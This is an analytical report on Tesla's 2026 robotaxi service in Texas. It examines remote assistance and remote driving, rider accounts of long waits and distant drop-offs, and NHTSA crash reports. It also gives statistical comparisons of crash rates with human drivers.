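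A separate objection concerns the end-to-end network. Mobileye's *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving* argued that such a system might run for a few hours between failures, far less than a driverless car needs, and that each tenfold improvement would be harder than the last. Mobileye sells competing technology, and its article predates the Robotaxi service. Tesla has since run driverless cars for many months, so the approach has probably come further than Mobileye expected, but it is hard to say how much further because Tesla does not disclose how often its staff help the cars.

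Tesla's robotaxi rides in 2026 show that a camera-only car can carry passengers without an employee on board, at least within narrow limits, but not yet that it can do so as safely as a car with more sensors.

### Help from a distance

Markey asked the seven companies whether their remote staff ever drive the vehicles. Six said no, and Tesla said its staff do in rare cases. The table combines the letters with figures on transmission delay that the companies gave Markey's office.

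| Company | May remote staff drive? | Where they work | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | No | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
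| Zoox | No | United States | 333 at worst |

According to Tesla's letter, when a request for help comes from a car or a rider, the software assigns it to an employee, who can talk to the rider, send the car guidance or change its path. The employee can also restart systems, change the destination, or nudge the car forwards or backwards. Employees drive the car remotely only as a last resort. Tesla wrote that this lets staff promptly move a car that has stopped in a bad place, without waiting for emergency services or a Tesla field worker to collect it.

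This is a reasonable purpose, since a stranded car can block an ambulance or lead to a collision. The danger is that the connection can lag or fail. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Claims Journal that remote driving could work for a test with ten cars, but called it "inherently unreliable technology" because the link will eventually fail at the worst moment. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's maximum of 10 mph, a car covers about 4.4 feet in that time. The low speed limit reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, and Motorhead counted five crashes in which a remote employee was driving.

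Tesla's remote staff work in Austin and Palo Alto. They must have held a US driving licence for at least three years. A typical shift includes seven and a half hours of active work. Markey also asked how many people work at each site, but Tesla did not give a number in its letter.

The six denials need some qualification too. Waymo has a tool with which an employee can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo wrote that nobody had used it outside training. Advice can also be dangerous without any remote driving. Markey's office cited a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. In Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*|

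, the argument is that people who make such decisions perform part of the driving task, whatever their employers call them.

Outsiders cannot always tell whether a remote worker is advising the car or driving it. Yoshida reports in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* that a Tesla robotaxi with a passenger on board got stuck in an Austin construction zone in February 2026. The passenger called for support, and the car took about four minutes to back up, edge forward and get out. Yoshida could not establish who had been driving.

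### Can a Level 4 car have a remote driver?

Tesla's manual, which the Texas Department of Public Safety publishes, describes the car's system as Level 4. Whether remote driving fits that label depends on how one reads SAE International's standard.

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, interpreted it strictly in an SAE International interview, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). She imagined a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it could pass only by crossing a double yellow line. She said the system is Level 3 if a remote employee steers the car around, and Level 4 if the employee sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre. The idea seems to be that passing a parked vehicle is ordinary driving, which a Level 4 system must do itself.

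On the lenient reading of the standard, a person who takes over remotely is briefly driving a Level 4 car, much as an owner might take the wheel to park. Under the 2016 edition of SAE International's *J3016*, a Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop by itself, but its maker may also allow a driver, including a remote one, to take over. In the 2021 edition, remote driving "is not driving automation", according to *Remote driving* (2025) from CCAM Taxonomy, an EU-funded glossary. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (2026) describes "event-based remote driving", in which a person drives a Level 4 or 5 car past a problem that its system cannot solve and then hands control back.

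The lenient reading fits the wording better, and Tesla's 2 mph rule is consistent with it. Wendling's view should still be taken seriously, because she was explaining a revision that her committee had just completed, and the 2016 text is older. Under the lenient reading, even a car that needed a remote driver on every trip could qualify as Level 4.

### The work people still do

Koopman argues in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that the choice between "driver" and "assistant" is too simple. He lists six roles for the people who help run these systems: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. Tesla staff fill several of them. A team called Mission Control coordinates rides, charging and maintenance. Support staff talk to riders and help stuck cars, and a field team goes to serious incidents.

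People who do not work for Tesla handle some of the tasks. According to the manual, emergency crews should block the car on all sides and chock its wheels, since a silent car may still be switched on. If remote staff cannot move the car, a uniformed officer can show a badge to a camera, get access to the controls and drive it away. Passengers have to shut the doors properly, because the car will not drive with one open.

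Waymo told Markey that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. These agents are a small part of its workforce, which also includes mechanics, electricians and the people who prepare cars for passengers. Tesla has published no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees it took to keep one to three cars running in Dallas or Houston.

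## What happened when people tried to get a ride?

In the first weeks, customers in Dallas and Houston often could not get a car, and some who did had trouble reaching their destinations. The evidence comes from a few reporters who tested the service and riders who posted videos of their trips.

### A first ride in Dallas

Chris Ramos, a Dallas resident who posts on X as TexasTSLA, was one of the first customers. He told Business Insider that he waited almost two hours for a car, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026). The car then took 54 minutes to cover about 11 miles. It mostly handled city streets smoothly, but it would not turn right at one red light, although it had at others. A driver behind honked four times and went around it. Ramos thought a sign had confused the car.

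Later the car missed an exit and ended up on a highway, where traffic was moving at 80 to 90 mph. It sped up to match the other cars, then began to slow down, and the screen showed it was looking for a safe place to pull over. A support agent came on the line, but the connection dropped within seconds. In part of the interview quoted in a forum post, *Tesla launches highway driving in Dallas*, Ramos said a Tesla employee then appeared to take over and kept the car moving in the slow lane until it left the highway.

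If an employee drove the car at highway speed, Tesla broke the 10 mph limit it had described to Senator Markey the month before. It seems more likely that the employee sent the car new instructions, which a passenger could easily mistake for remote driving.

The car then tried to drop Ramos off 2.6 miles from his destination. It got stuck in a loop and circled a hotel five times. Support staff needed several minutes to redirect it, and one of them asked Ramos whether he could change the destination on the screen himself. At another point, the screen froze on a message telling him to exit safely while the car was going 40 mph. The Miami Herald wrote that obeying the message would almost certainly have ended in tragedy, though few passengers would open a door at that speed. While the screen was frozen, Ramos also couldn't use the map or the air conditioning controls.

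The OECD's public database of AI incidents also includes the highway episode, under the title *Tesla Robotaxi Malfunctions on Dallas Highway, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026). The entry is an AI-generated summary of the same ride, so it does not count as a second case.

### The Reuters tests in Dallas and Houston

On May 12, 2026, Reuters published the results of tests in all three Texas cities. Its reporters took rides in Dallas and Houston, and a reporter in Austin logged waiting times over three weeks.

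The Dallas reporter wanted to go from Southern Methodist University to City Hall, about 5 miles south, on a Monday afternoon. He first requested a car at 4:55 p.m. For the next half hour, the app showed either "high service demand" or "no rides available nearby". He also checked Uber at about the same time.

| Stage of the trip | Tesla Robotaxi | Uber's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for an available car | 36 minutes | None |
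| Waiting for it to arrive | 19 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Riding | Nearly 35 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Walking from the drop-off point | 15 minutes | Not given |
| Total | About 1 hour 45 minutes | 30 minutes |

More than half of the total Robotaxi trip time passed before the reporter got into the car. The ride was slow because the car avoided North Central Expressway, the main road into downtown. It ended at a parking lot instead of City Hall. When the reporter pressed the support button, an agent said the area was "restricted", although it was inside Tesla's published map. "We're still in the beta version," the agent added.

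He booked rides to two other places downtown, and both times the app showed a drop-off point about a 15-minute walk from his destination. On the trip to a farmers' market, the car left him on the wrong side of a freeway, and the suggested walk took him under overpasses full of trash.

On another ride, the car failed four times to make a left turn opposite a freeway off-ramp with "do not enter" signs. Each time, it went straight and circled the block with right turns. The reporter described the problem to a remote attendant, and the car made the turn soon after. The timing suggests the attendant helped, but Reuters does not report what the attendant did.

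In a shorter test in Houston, a second reporter got one ride on a weeknight. When she tried to book another, the app offered the same car, 13 minutes away, and later cancelled the booking. She searched for 30 more minutes, found nothing and took an Uber.

The Reuters article describes the 36-minute search as part of the two-hour trip, but the Star-Telegram's *Tesla's plans for Robotaxi dominance hit major snag in Austin* (2026) attributes them to two different Dallas reporters, making one test look like two.

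### Waiting times in Austin

Austin had about 50 Tesla robotaxis at the time, some of them with safety monitors, so the service there should have been much better. A Reuters reporter checked the app eight times a day for three weeks in April, from morning through evening:

- The wait was longer than 15 minutes about half of the time.
- It was at least 25 minutes in more than a quarter of the checks.
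- No car was available in 27 percent of cases.

Reuters does not say whether the first two figures include the times when no car was available, so a customer could have expected a car within 15 minutes in anywhere from a quarter to half of the checks.

This is the best evidence on availability from that spring, because the reporter followed a schedule and recorded good results as well as bad. Eight checks a day for three weeks is about 168 checks, so chance alone could move the 27 percent figure by about seven points in either direction, and probably by more, since checks on the same day are likely to resemble each other. The recorded waits were the app's estimates, and customers may wait longer than that, as in Houston, where the app quoted 13 minutes for a car that never came.

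Reporters from the Austin American-Statesman also had to wait for the two Tesla rides they ordered, 29 minutes for one and 13 minutes for the other, according to the Star-Telegram. The usual wait for a Waymo in the city was a few minutes.

The tests in Dallas and Houston are much weaker evidence about typical waits. The Dallas reporter began looking for a car just before 5 p.m. on a weekday, when demand for taxis is usually high, and the Houston reporter tried on a single evening. Waits might have been shorter at other times of day. But a few rides are enough to show that a problem exists, especially when people run into it independently. Ramos and the Reuters reporter both found that a car could set out for a drop-off point far from where they wanted to go. These rides can't show how often that happened.

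### Rides from August to November

Tesla had far more cars by late summer, so the waits Reuters measured in April and May are a poor guide to the service at the end of the year. The Texas Tribune (2026), citing Robotaxi Tracker, reported in September that more than 200 cars were running without safety monitors in Texas and Florida.

But complaints about routes and drop-offs continued. Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxi' sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride* collected several from August. Reggie Overton, who calls himself a "Tesla Ambassador", got into a robotaxi in Texas to go somewhere 2.3 miles away, and the car estimated the trip at 66 minutes. Support staff told him this was a bug. The estimate fell to 16 minutes while the route stayed the same, then rose to 57. An employee could see the problem but said he could not reroute the car. Overton's group got out and called an Uber. Tesla refunded the fare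 after his post about the ride drew more than 630,000 views.

The same article follows TexasTSLA through a bad week in Dallas:

- On August 17 a car left him 3 miles from his own car because it was too late at night. At 9:30 that evening the app had rejected a destination because the trip would outlast the vehicle's "remaining service time".
- Two days later he took three rides. On one, the car missed the drop-off, and he said support staff had to "manually drive" it there. On another, the car kept passing the destination until his group gave up and walked.
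- By August 21 he had filmed a robotaxi stuck in the middle of the road, and he announced that he was done with the service.

Electrek treats such complaints as especially telling because they come from Tesla fans. Fans have little reason to invent faults, and TexasTSLA, the same Chris Ramos whose first ride made the news in April, filmed the ones he reported. But he says in his profile that he loves finding bugs in Teslas, so he may take more rides than most people and push the service harder. Many of the best-known failures in Dallas happened to him, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often rides go wrong.

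Tesla reported that its driverless cars in Dallas had driven 608,130 miles by October 18. Even at 15 miles per trip, including the empty driving before and after, that would be about 40,000 trips. There is no public account of most of them.

In September, a rider in Austin reported that a Cybercab took 70 minutes to reach the Domain, a shopping district, on what should have been a 10-minute trip. In *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, Lambert (2026) attributes the delay to the robotaxi still being unable to use highways.

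Two accounts of Cybercab rides in November disagree completely. Lowe (2026), in *I rode in Cybercab and now think Waymo's days could be numbered*, was impressed by the car in Austin. The article's summary calls the car Level 5, which is wrong because the taxi works only inside a mapped zone.

Three days later, Potter retold a column by the British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*. Clarkson had booked two cars in Texas. The first stopped around the corner from the pick-up point and stayed there while its onboard assistant kept announcing that it was moving. The second drove normally at first, but Clarkson wrote that it then ran red lights, braked for obstacles that weren't there, and drove past several good stopping places at the destination. Running a red light would be much more serious than leaving a passenger with a long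 walk, but the only evidence for it is Clarkson's own account, in a column written partly to entertain.

Clarkson's ride almost certainly took place in Austin, because Tesla did not bring the Cybercab to Dallas until about November 19, as Kothari reported in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Houston still had only Model Ys then. Detailed accounts of rides in Dallas after August, or in Houston after May, are hard to find, so it is unclear how well the service was working in either city by December.

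### Too few cars, or too many limits?

The simplest explanation for the long waits in spring is that there were very few cars. By May 3, observers had seen a total of five driverless Teslas in Dallas and six in Houston, according to Dallas Express' *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Gains Ground In Dallas As Texas Driverless Race Grows* (2026). The Reuters reporter's trip to City Hall occupied a car for about 54 minutes, including the drive to pick him up. If that was typical, five cars in constant use could carry five or six parties an hour across the whole service area, and two or three extra customers would be enough to trigger the "high service demand" message.

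A shortage of cars does not explain why a car would avoid an expressway or stop 15 minutes' walk from City Hall. Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi's 'convenience issues' are hiding the real safety bottleneck* (2026) argues that safety limits cause all of these problems. On this view, Tesla keeps its cars on slower streets, where mistakes do less harm, and out of places where it does not trust the software. It also keeps the fleet small, because more cars would drive more miles and have more crashes. Electrek points out that Musk told investors in April that safety validation was what limited the expansion.

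The argument is strongest for roads and drop-off points. The support agent used the word "restricted", which implies that Tesla had deliberately closed part of downtown to its cars. The highway limit was apparently still in force in September, when the fleet was several times larger. If a lack of cars had caused the detours, they should have become rarer as Tesla added more.

Weather may also limit the service. Electrek (2026) reported at the launch that the service still shut down in rain, and that Houston has more than 100 rainy days a year. According to Tesla's manual from the same month, the cars are designed to drive in light and moderate rain, so the company may have been running the service more cautiously than the design required.

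The argument is weaker on the size of the fleet. Any taxi company has more crashes if it drives more miles, so the risk of crashes alone cannot explain why Tesla stayed small while others grew. Tesla also needed somewhere to clean, charge and repair the cars. In May it was still seeking permits for a 35,000-square-foot robotaxi hub in Irving, near Dallas, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). Musk had told investors in April that the robotaxis were using Tesla's existing charging stations and service centres. Relying on those sites would be a much bigger problem for a fleet of five hundred cars than for one of five.

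Some of the failures look more like navigation mistakes than caution. If Tesla had forbidden the left turn that one car kept missing, the navigation system should have chosen another route instead of bringing the car back to the same corner four times. Electrek, however, counts the missed turns among the signs that a car had reached the edge of the area where it could drive safely. Circling a hotel and quoting 66 minutes for 2.3 miles also look like navigation mistakes. Ramos blamed the maps, and wrote that people who use FSD in their own cars had complained about the same thing.

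Limiting which roads the cars can use also makes a shortage of cars worse. If the car to City Hall had matched Uber's estimate of 22 minutes, it would have been free for the next customer 13 minutes sooner. At that pace, five cars could have served about seven parties an hour instead of five or six. Opening the expressway would have had roughly the same effect as adding between one and two cars.

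## What do the crash reports show?

Between July 2025 and September 2026, Tesla reported 43 crashes involving its robotaxis. Among the crashes with public details, most happened at low speed, and other drivers caused about half. Almost all the evidence comes from reports that Tesla must send to NHTSA under rules that cover even minor contact an ordinary driver wouldn't report.

### What Tesla has to report

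NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads. It took effect on June 16, 2025, six days before Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin. A company that fails to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A car can also be "involved" without touching anything if its steering or braking contributed to someone else's collision. The definition applies regardless of who was at fault. NHTSA is looking for defects, and a car that fails to detect a chain at 5 mph may have a defect that would be more serious at 30 mph.

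The order applies if the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash because a human took over at the last moment. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

| Deadline | Crashes it covers |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs a tow |
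| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something |

The $1,000 threshold slightly biases the count against the robotaxi. Tesla must report a crash in which its car scrapes a pole and does $50 of damage, but not one in which another driver bumps a parked Tesla and does $500 of damage.

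These reporting duties depend on the system's level of automation, not on whether a safety monitor is in the car. For Level 2 cars, companies report only crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla's Bay Area cars run the Level 2 version of FSD, so the counts below exclude their minor crashes.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a guide to the published data, states that companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far they drive. The counts alone therefore cannot show which company is safer. Early reports can also be wrong, because a company must file as soon as it hears of a crash, even if it has not verified anything. Tesla first reported airbag deployments and tows in two of its 2025 crashes and later corrected both reports. In December 2025 it added an injury to a July crash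 that it had listed as property damage only.

### From 14 crashes to 43

Many articles about the Dallas and Houston launch repeated a figure of 14 crashes, which was two months old by then and covered only Austin. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) reported it on February 18, when five of the 14 were new. A 15th crash had become public by mid-March, and two more happened that month, so the total on launch day was at least 17.

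| When reported, in 2026 | Total | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| February 18 | 14 | Five crashes from December and January |
| March 16 | 15 | A car hit a construction barricade in January |
| Mid-May | 17 | Two drivers hit stationary Teslas from behind in March |
| July 20 | 22 | The first reports from Dallas and Houston |
| November 24 | 43 | Crashes through September, 24 of them driverless |

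The last total, 43, comes from Motorhead, the newsletter critical of Tesla, so it needs checking. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) gives the July figure of 22. Tesla then filed two more reports for June. Motorhead counts three driverless crashes in July, nine in August and six in September. These add up to 42, and the remaining crash would be one with a monitor on board. The total is therefore probably right or very close.

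### The 17 narratives

Until May 2026, outsiders could see the speed of each Tesla crash and the kind of object involved, but not how the crash happened. The order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the narrative. Tesla withheld every narrative in full, which no other operator did, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla had argued that making the information public would harm it financially.

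Tesla then filed the reports again without the redactions. In Platform Aeronaut's copy of one, *Report 13781-11507*, Tesla states that the update adds no new incident and does not materially change the facts.

Some earlier accounts were unfair to Tesla. Gioino's Fortune article *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (2026) described the July crash with the added injury as a right-turn crash into an SUV. In Tesla's narrative, the SUV hit the back of the robotaxi, which was moving forward at 2 mph while yielding to traffic. OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi AI System Involved in Multiple Low-Speed Crashes* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributed the 15th crash to the AI system. That was almost certainly the barricade crash, in which a remote employee was driving.

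Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, published all 17 narratives on the electric-vehicle site EVwire and labelled each by cause:

| What happened | Crashes | Speed of the Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | 0 mph in six cases, 2 and 6 mph in the others |
| The Tesla made contact while the software was driving | 7 | 1 to 27 mph |
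| The Tesla made contact while a remote employee was driving | 2 | 8 and 9 mph |

The average speed was 5.9 mph and the median was 2 mph. Most drivers who hit a stationary Tesla rear-ended it at a red light or stop sign. A city bus turning a corner scraped one car with its bicycle rack. A pedicab clipped a mirror, and someone on a motor scooter bumped a Tesla from behind and fled along the sidewalk.

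The seven contacts under software control were mostly scrapes in tight spaces. One car reversed because an alley was blocked and hit a wooden electricity pole. Another touched a kerb while backing into a parking space. Two caught a side mirror, one on a parked tow truck and the other on a trailer hitch sticking out into the street. One drove into a metal chain at the entrance to a parking lot. Another punctured a tyre on uneven pavement and touched a kerb as it pulled over. The fastest of the 17 crashes, at 27 mph, involved a dog that ran into an intersection while the Tesla had a green light. The car slowed and steered left but still hit the dog, which ran away.

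Electrek concluded that the system was not at fault in most of the crashes. By Alvarez's labels, it was not at fault in eight of the 17, or nine counting the one involving the dog. Tesla blamed the other party in all eight collisions with another moving road user, whereas an average driver would be at fault in roughly half of such cases. The software seems to have been good at keeping clear of traffic and noticeably worse at judging small distances to stationary objects such as poles and parked trucks.

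Tesla wrote these accounts, so they warrant some caution. A driver who stops or hesitates where others don't expect it may also get hit from behind more often without being legally at fault. The accounts don't include how sharply the cars had braked.

All 17 cars had a safety monitor on board, so the narratives describe how the software and the monitor performed together. They leave out any crash that the monitor prevented.

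### When a remote employee was driving

In July 2025 a robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and its monitor asked for help. A remote employee took control, accelerated, turned left, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the employee who took over drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both speeds were within the 10 mph limit that Tesla later described to Senator Markey.

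The third case came from Houston in May. Two more had followed by September, bringing Motorhead's count to five. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the employee took over. Tesla marked its own system as engaged in all five, which follows from the order if the software had been driving within the previous 30 seconds. In two of the reports, Tesla left the remote operator field blank, so the operator is mentioned only in the narrative.

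Electrek wrote that every remote intervention in the crash reports had ended in a collision. Successful interventions don't produce crash reports, so the failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many there were.

Tesla says remote driving is rare and slow, so it must make up a tiny share of the fleet's miles, yet it accounts for five of the 43 crashes. It was probably much riskier per mile than the software, perhaps partly because staff take over only when a car is already in an awkward place. Motorhead found no remote driver at the controls in any of more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021.

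### Dallas and Houston

Published accounts identify four crash reports from the two cities through September 2026:

| Month | City | What happened | Speed | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Houston | A remote employee drove the car into a tree stump | 2 mph | Not stated |
| May | Dallas | The car hit a chain across a parking lot entrance | 5 mph | None |
| June | Dallas | Another vehicle reversed into the parked robotaxi | 0 mph | None |
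| September | Dallas | The car drove over a pothole near a work zone | About 29 mph | Two, one of whom reported seeking medical care |

The list may be incomplete. Tesla reported 18 driverless crashes from July to September, and few accounts give the city.

The Houston car had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. While an employee was guiding it remotely, it went onto a grassy slope and struck a stump that Tesla described as hidden. Tesla called the employee a "remote assistance operator" in the narrative but, for the first time, listed a remote driver in the form. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

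The Dallas crash into a chain is more worrying than the crash into a stump, although it did no more harm. A Tesla had hit a chain in the same kind of place in Austin eight months earlier, at 6 mph, so either Tesla had not fixed the problem or the fix did not work everywhere. Cameras may be bad at seeing thin chains, but that may not be the whole explanation. Waymo's cars also have lidar, and the company still recalled more than 1,200 of them in 2025 because its software let them run into chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

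The pothole case is the only one of the four with a reported injury. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reproduces Tesla's summary, in which one customer "alleged they sought medical care". NHTSA's file lists the case as a minor injury with hospitalization. The order requires a company to report an allegation before checking it, so the entry doesn't establish that the pothole injured anyone. It also doesn't show whether an attentive driver could have seen the hole in time.

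Electrek noted that Dallas and Houston each had a crash in May, though both had far fewer cars than Austin. At about that time, Robotaxi Tracker listed seven active cars in Dallas, three in Houston and roughly 16 in Austin. The new cities therefore had two crashes with ten cars, compared with two crashes with roughly 16 cars in Austin in the same batch of reports. These numbers are much too small to show that the new cities were more dangerous.

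### A quiet June and a busier August

In August, EVwire reported that the robotaxis had gone a month without causing a crash (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*). It based this on two crash reports for June, and the Tesla was stationary in both. One was the Dallas alley case. In the other, an SUV behind a robotaxi at a red light in Austin tried to change lanes, hit a passing car and then struck the Tesla (copy in Platform Aeronaut, *Report 13781-15809*).

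There was also a third crash in June, which Tesla had reported separately under the five-day rule because its car needed a tow. According to the report's narrative, an SUV in an Austin parking lot reversed into the front of a stopped robotaxi, but in another field Tesla listed its own car as backing up. Electrek suggested the car may have been trying to get out of the way. If so, the headline is still accurate, though three crashes are not much evidence for it.

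Driverless crashes then rose from three a month to nine in August, then fell to six in September. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* described an incident in August. If the monthly risk had stayed the same since May, there would be only about a 2 percent chance of 15 or more of the 24 crashes falling in the last two months, so the increase was probably real.

An increase in crashes could reflect a larger fleet rather than worse driving. Tesla had 181 vehicles on the Texas register in mid-August and 476 on September 22. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles, which would suggest that the driving got worse. But a few more or fewer crashes would change that result, and registrations are a poor substitute for monthly mileage.

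The reports also include a new kind of car, the Cybercab. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight Cybercab crashes by November. Four involved driverless taxis in Austin. In the other four, a human was supervising a version with a steering wheel and pedals, in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah. Motorhead's total of 43 crashes cannot include all eight, because only 19 of the 43 had a human supervisor on board and 17 of those happened before April. At most two could be supervised Cybercab crashes.

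Accounts of the injuries conflict. Loynds describes an Austin crash at 5 mph that sent someone to hospital. *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, from the Turkish technology site Webtekno, reports that the four driverless Cybercabs were going no faster than about 5 mph and that both injury crashes happened in faster tests with a driver. Motorhead mentions only one driverless crash with hospitalization, in a passage about August and September. The Dallas pothole case would account for it, which makes Webtekno's version more likely. NHTSA has since opened an audit of the Cybercab's safety certification and a review of alleged speeding in school zones, though neither arose from the crash totals.

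### How often do the cars crash?

In February, news outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing once every 57,000 miles. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) credits the estimate to Electrek. The estimate divides 14 crashes by roughly 800,000 miles. Tesla's cars had covered about 700,000 paid miles through November, according to Gioino, and the rest of the total is an extrapolation to mid-January.

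With so few crashes, luck has a large effect on the result. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. For 14 observed crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average over that distance is about 7.7 to 23.5. Dividing the mileage by those limits gives a range for the miles per crash. The same calculation works for the driverless cars, using Motorhead's count of 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles.

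| Cars | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, with monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | About 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000–105,000 |
| Driverless, January 22 to September 2026 | 24 | About 2 million | 83,000 | 56,000–130,000 |

The driverless cars look better, but the ranges overlap widely. If both groups had the same underlying rate, the driverless cars would come out ahead by at least this much about one time in six by chance. The figures also don't show that monitors were useless, because Tesla first sent its driverless cars out in a small part of Austin, and they ran newer software.

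These ranges account only for chance. The mileage in the first row is also a problem because it is an estimate of paid miles, which would normally exclude driving without a customer, but at least six of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger in the car. If the mileage does exclude empty trips, the calculation counts the crashes on those trips but not the distance. The widely quoted figure therefore probably makes Tesla look worse than it was. Five to eight of the 14 cars had a passenger on board, and counting only those crashes would give one crash per 100,000 to 160,000 paid miles.

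### Do they crash more often than people?

Gioino compared the 57,000 miles with two figures for human drivers. Tesla's own safety report gives one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which means the robotaxis crashed four times as often. A figure attributed to NHTSA is one crash every 500,000 miles, which means they crashed more than eight times as often. With the later driverless figure of 83,000 miles, the ratios fall to a little under three and about six.

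Chance does not explain the gap, since even the favourable end of the driverless range, 130,000 miles, is well short of 229,000. But the driverless and human figures cover different kinds of crash. Even the two human baselines seem to differ in this way, since one is more than twice the other. For its separate estimate of major collisions, Tesla divides all the miles Americans drive by the number of vehicles in a federal estimate of investigated crashes. Any such baseline depends on somebody having recorded the crash. Tesla reported a car touching a kerb at 2 mph and a pedicab knocking a car's mirror, and few people would call the police about either.

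The "four times worse" result depends mostly on which minor crashes one counts. Only five of the first 14 crashes were collisions with another moving motor vehicle: two SUVs, a bus, a scooter, and a car going the wrong way in a parking lot. Five in 800,000 miles is one per 160,000 miles, with a 95 percent range of about 69,000 to 490,000. That range includes the first human baseline and nearly reaches the second. The comparison is rough, because a person might have reported the fence crash but not the scooter crash.

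The published ratios may also compare different units. The robotaxi figure counts each Tesla involved in a crash. If the 500,000-mile figure counts whole crashes, many of which involve two or more vehicles, then the average driver is in a crash considerably more often than once every 500,000 miles. National averages also include a lot of motorway driving, where there are fewer crashes per mile, while Tesla's taxis mostly use city streets. Both points suggest that the published ratios overstate Tesla's crash rate relative to the average driver's.

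At the robotaxis' rate of one contact per 57,000 miles, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would have one every four or five years, including those that other people cause. Tesla's software or staff made eight of the first 14 contacts. That is one per 100,000 miles, or one every seven or eight years for the same driver, and many careful people do no better.

Tesla's supporters also point out that somebody else was often to blame. That is a fair response to the claim that the software caused 14 or 43 crashes, but a weaker one to comparisons of crash rates. Human baselines also include crashes in which somebody else hit the driver, so excluding such crashes only for Tesla would bias the comparison in its favour.

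The low severity of the crashes is the better defence of Tesla's record. The 17 narratives describe no serious injury. The monitor in the car that the SUV hit at 2 mph reported minor pain and sought a medical evaluation, and Claims Journal mentions one other July crash with minor injuries. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, an article on a vendor's blog, says that William White, the Austin police lieutenant, confirmed that there had been no major crashes and that officers had issued no traffic citations to the robotaxis. His statement about crashes agrees with the federal reports. The lack of citations is weaker evidence of safe driving, since White also described the cars speeding on test rides.

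### What a sound comparison needs

Without mileage figures, crash counts mostly measure how much each company drives. Waymo filed 46 monthly reports for June 2026 and 22 five-day reports in July, while Tesla had three crashes in June. Avride, with a much smaller fleet than Waymo, filed seven reports from Dallas alone that month. The raw counts make Waymo look far more dangerous than Tesla, but Waymo was running nearly 3,900 cars, as Alvarez noted, and providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

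Waymo compared its crash record over 127 million driverless miles with that of human drivers in the same areas. This comparison avoids several of the problems in the Tesla calculations. Besides the drop in serious-injury crashes it reported to Markey, Waymo found 80 percent fewer injury-causing crashes, according to Gioino.

Counting injuries matters because people are much more likely to record a crash that hurts someone than one that only scrapes a mirror. Using the same areas keeps rural roads and distant cities out of the human average. Over 127 million miles, even fairly rare crashes happen often enough to count. Waymo did the comparison itself and has an interest in a good result, but it publishes detailed narratives in its federal reports, so outsiders can check its crashes one by one.

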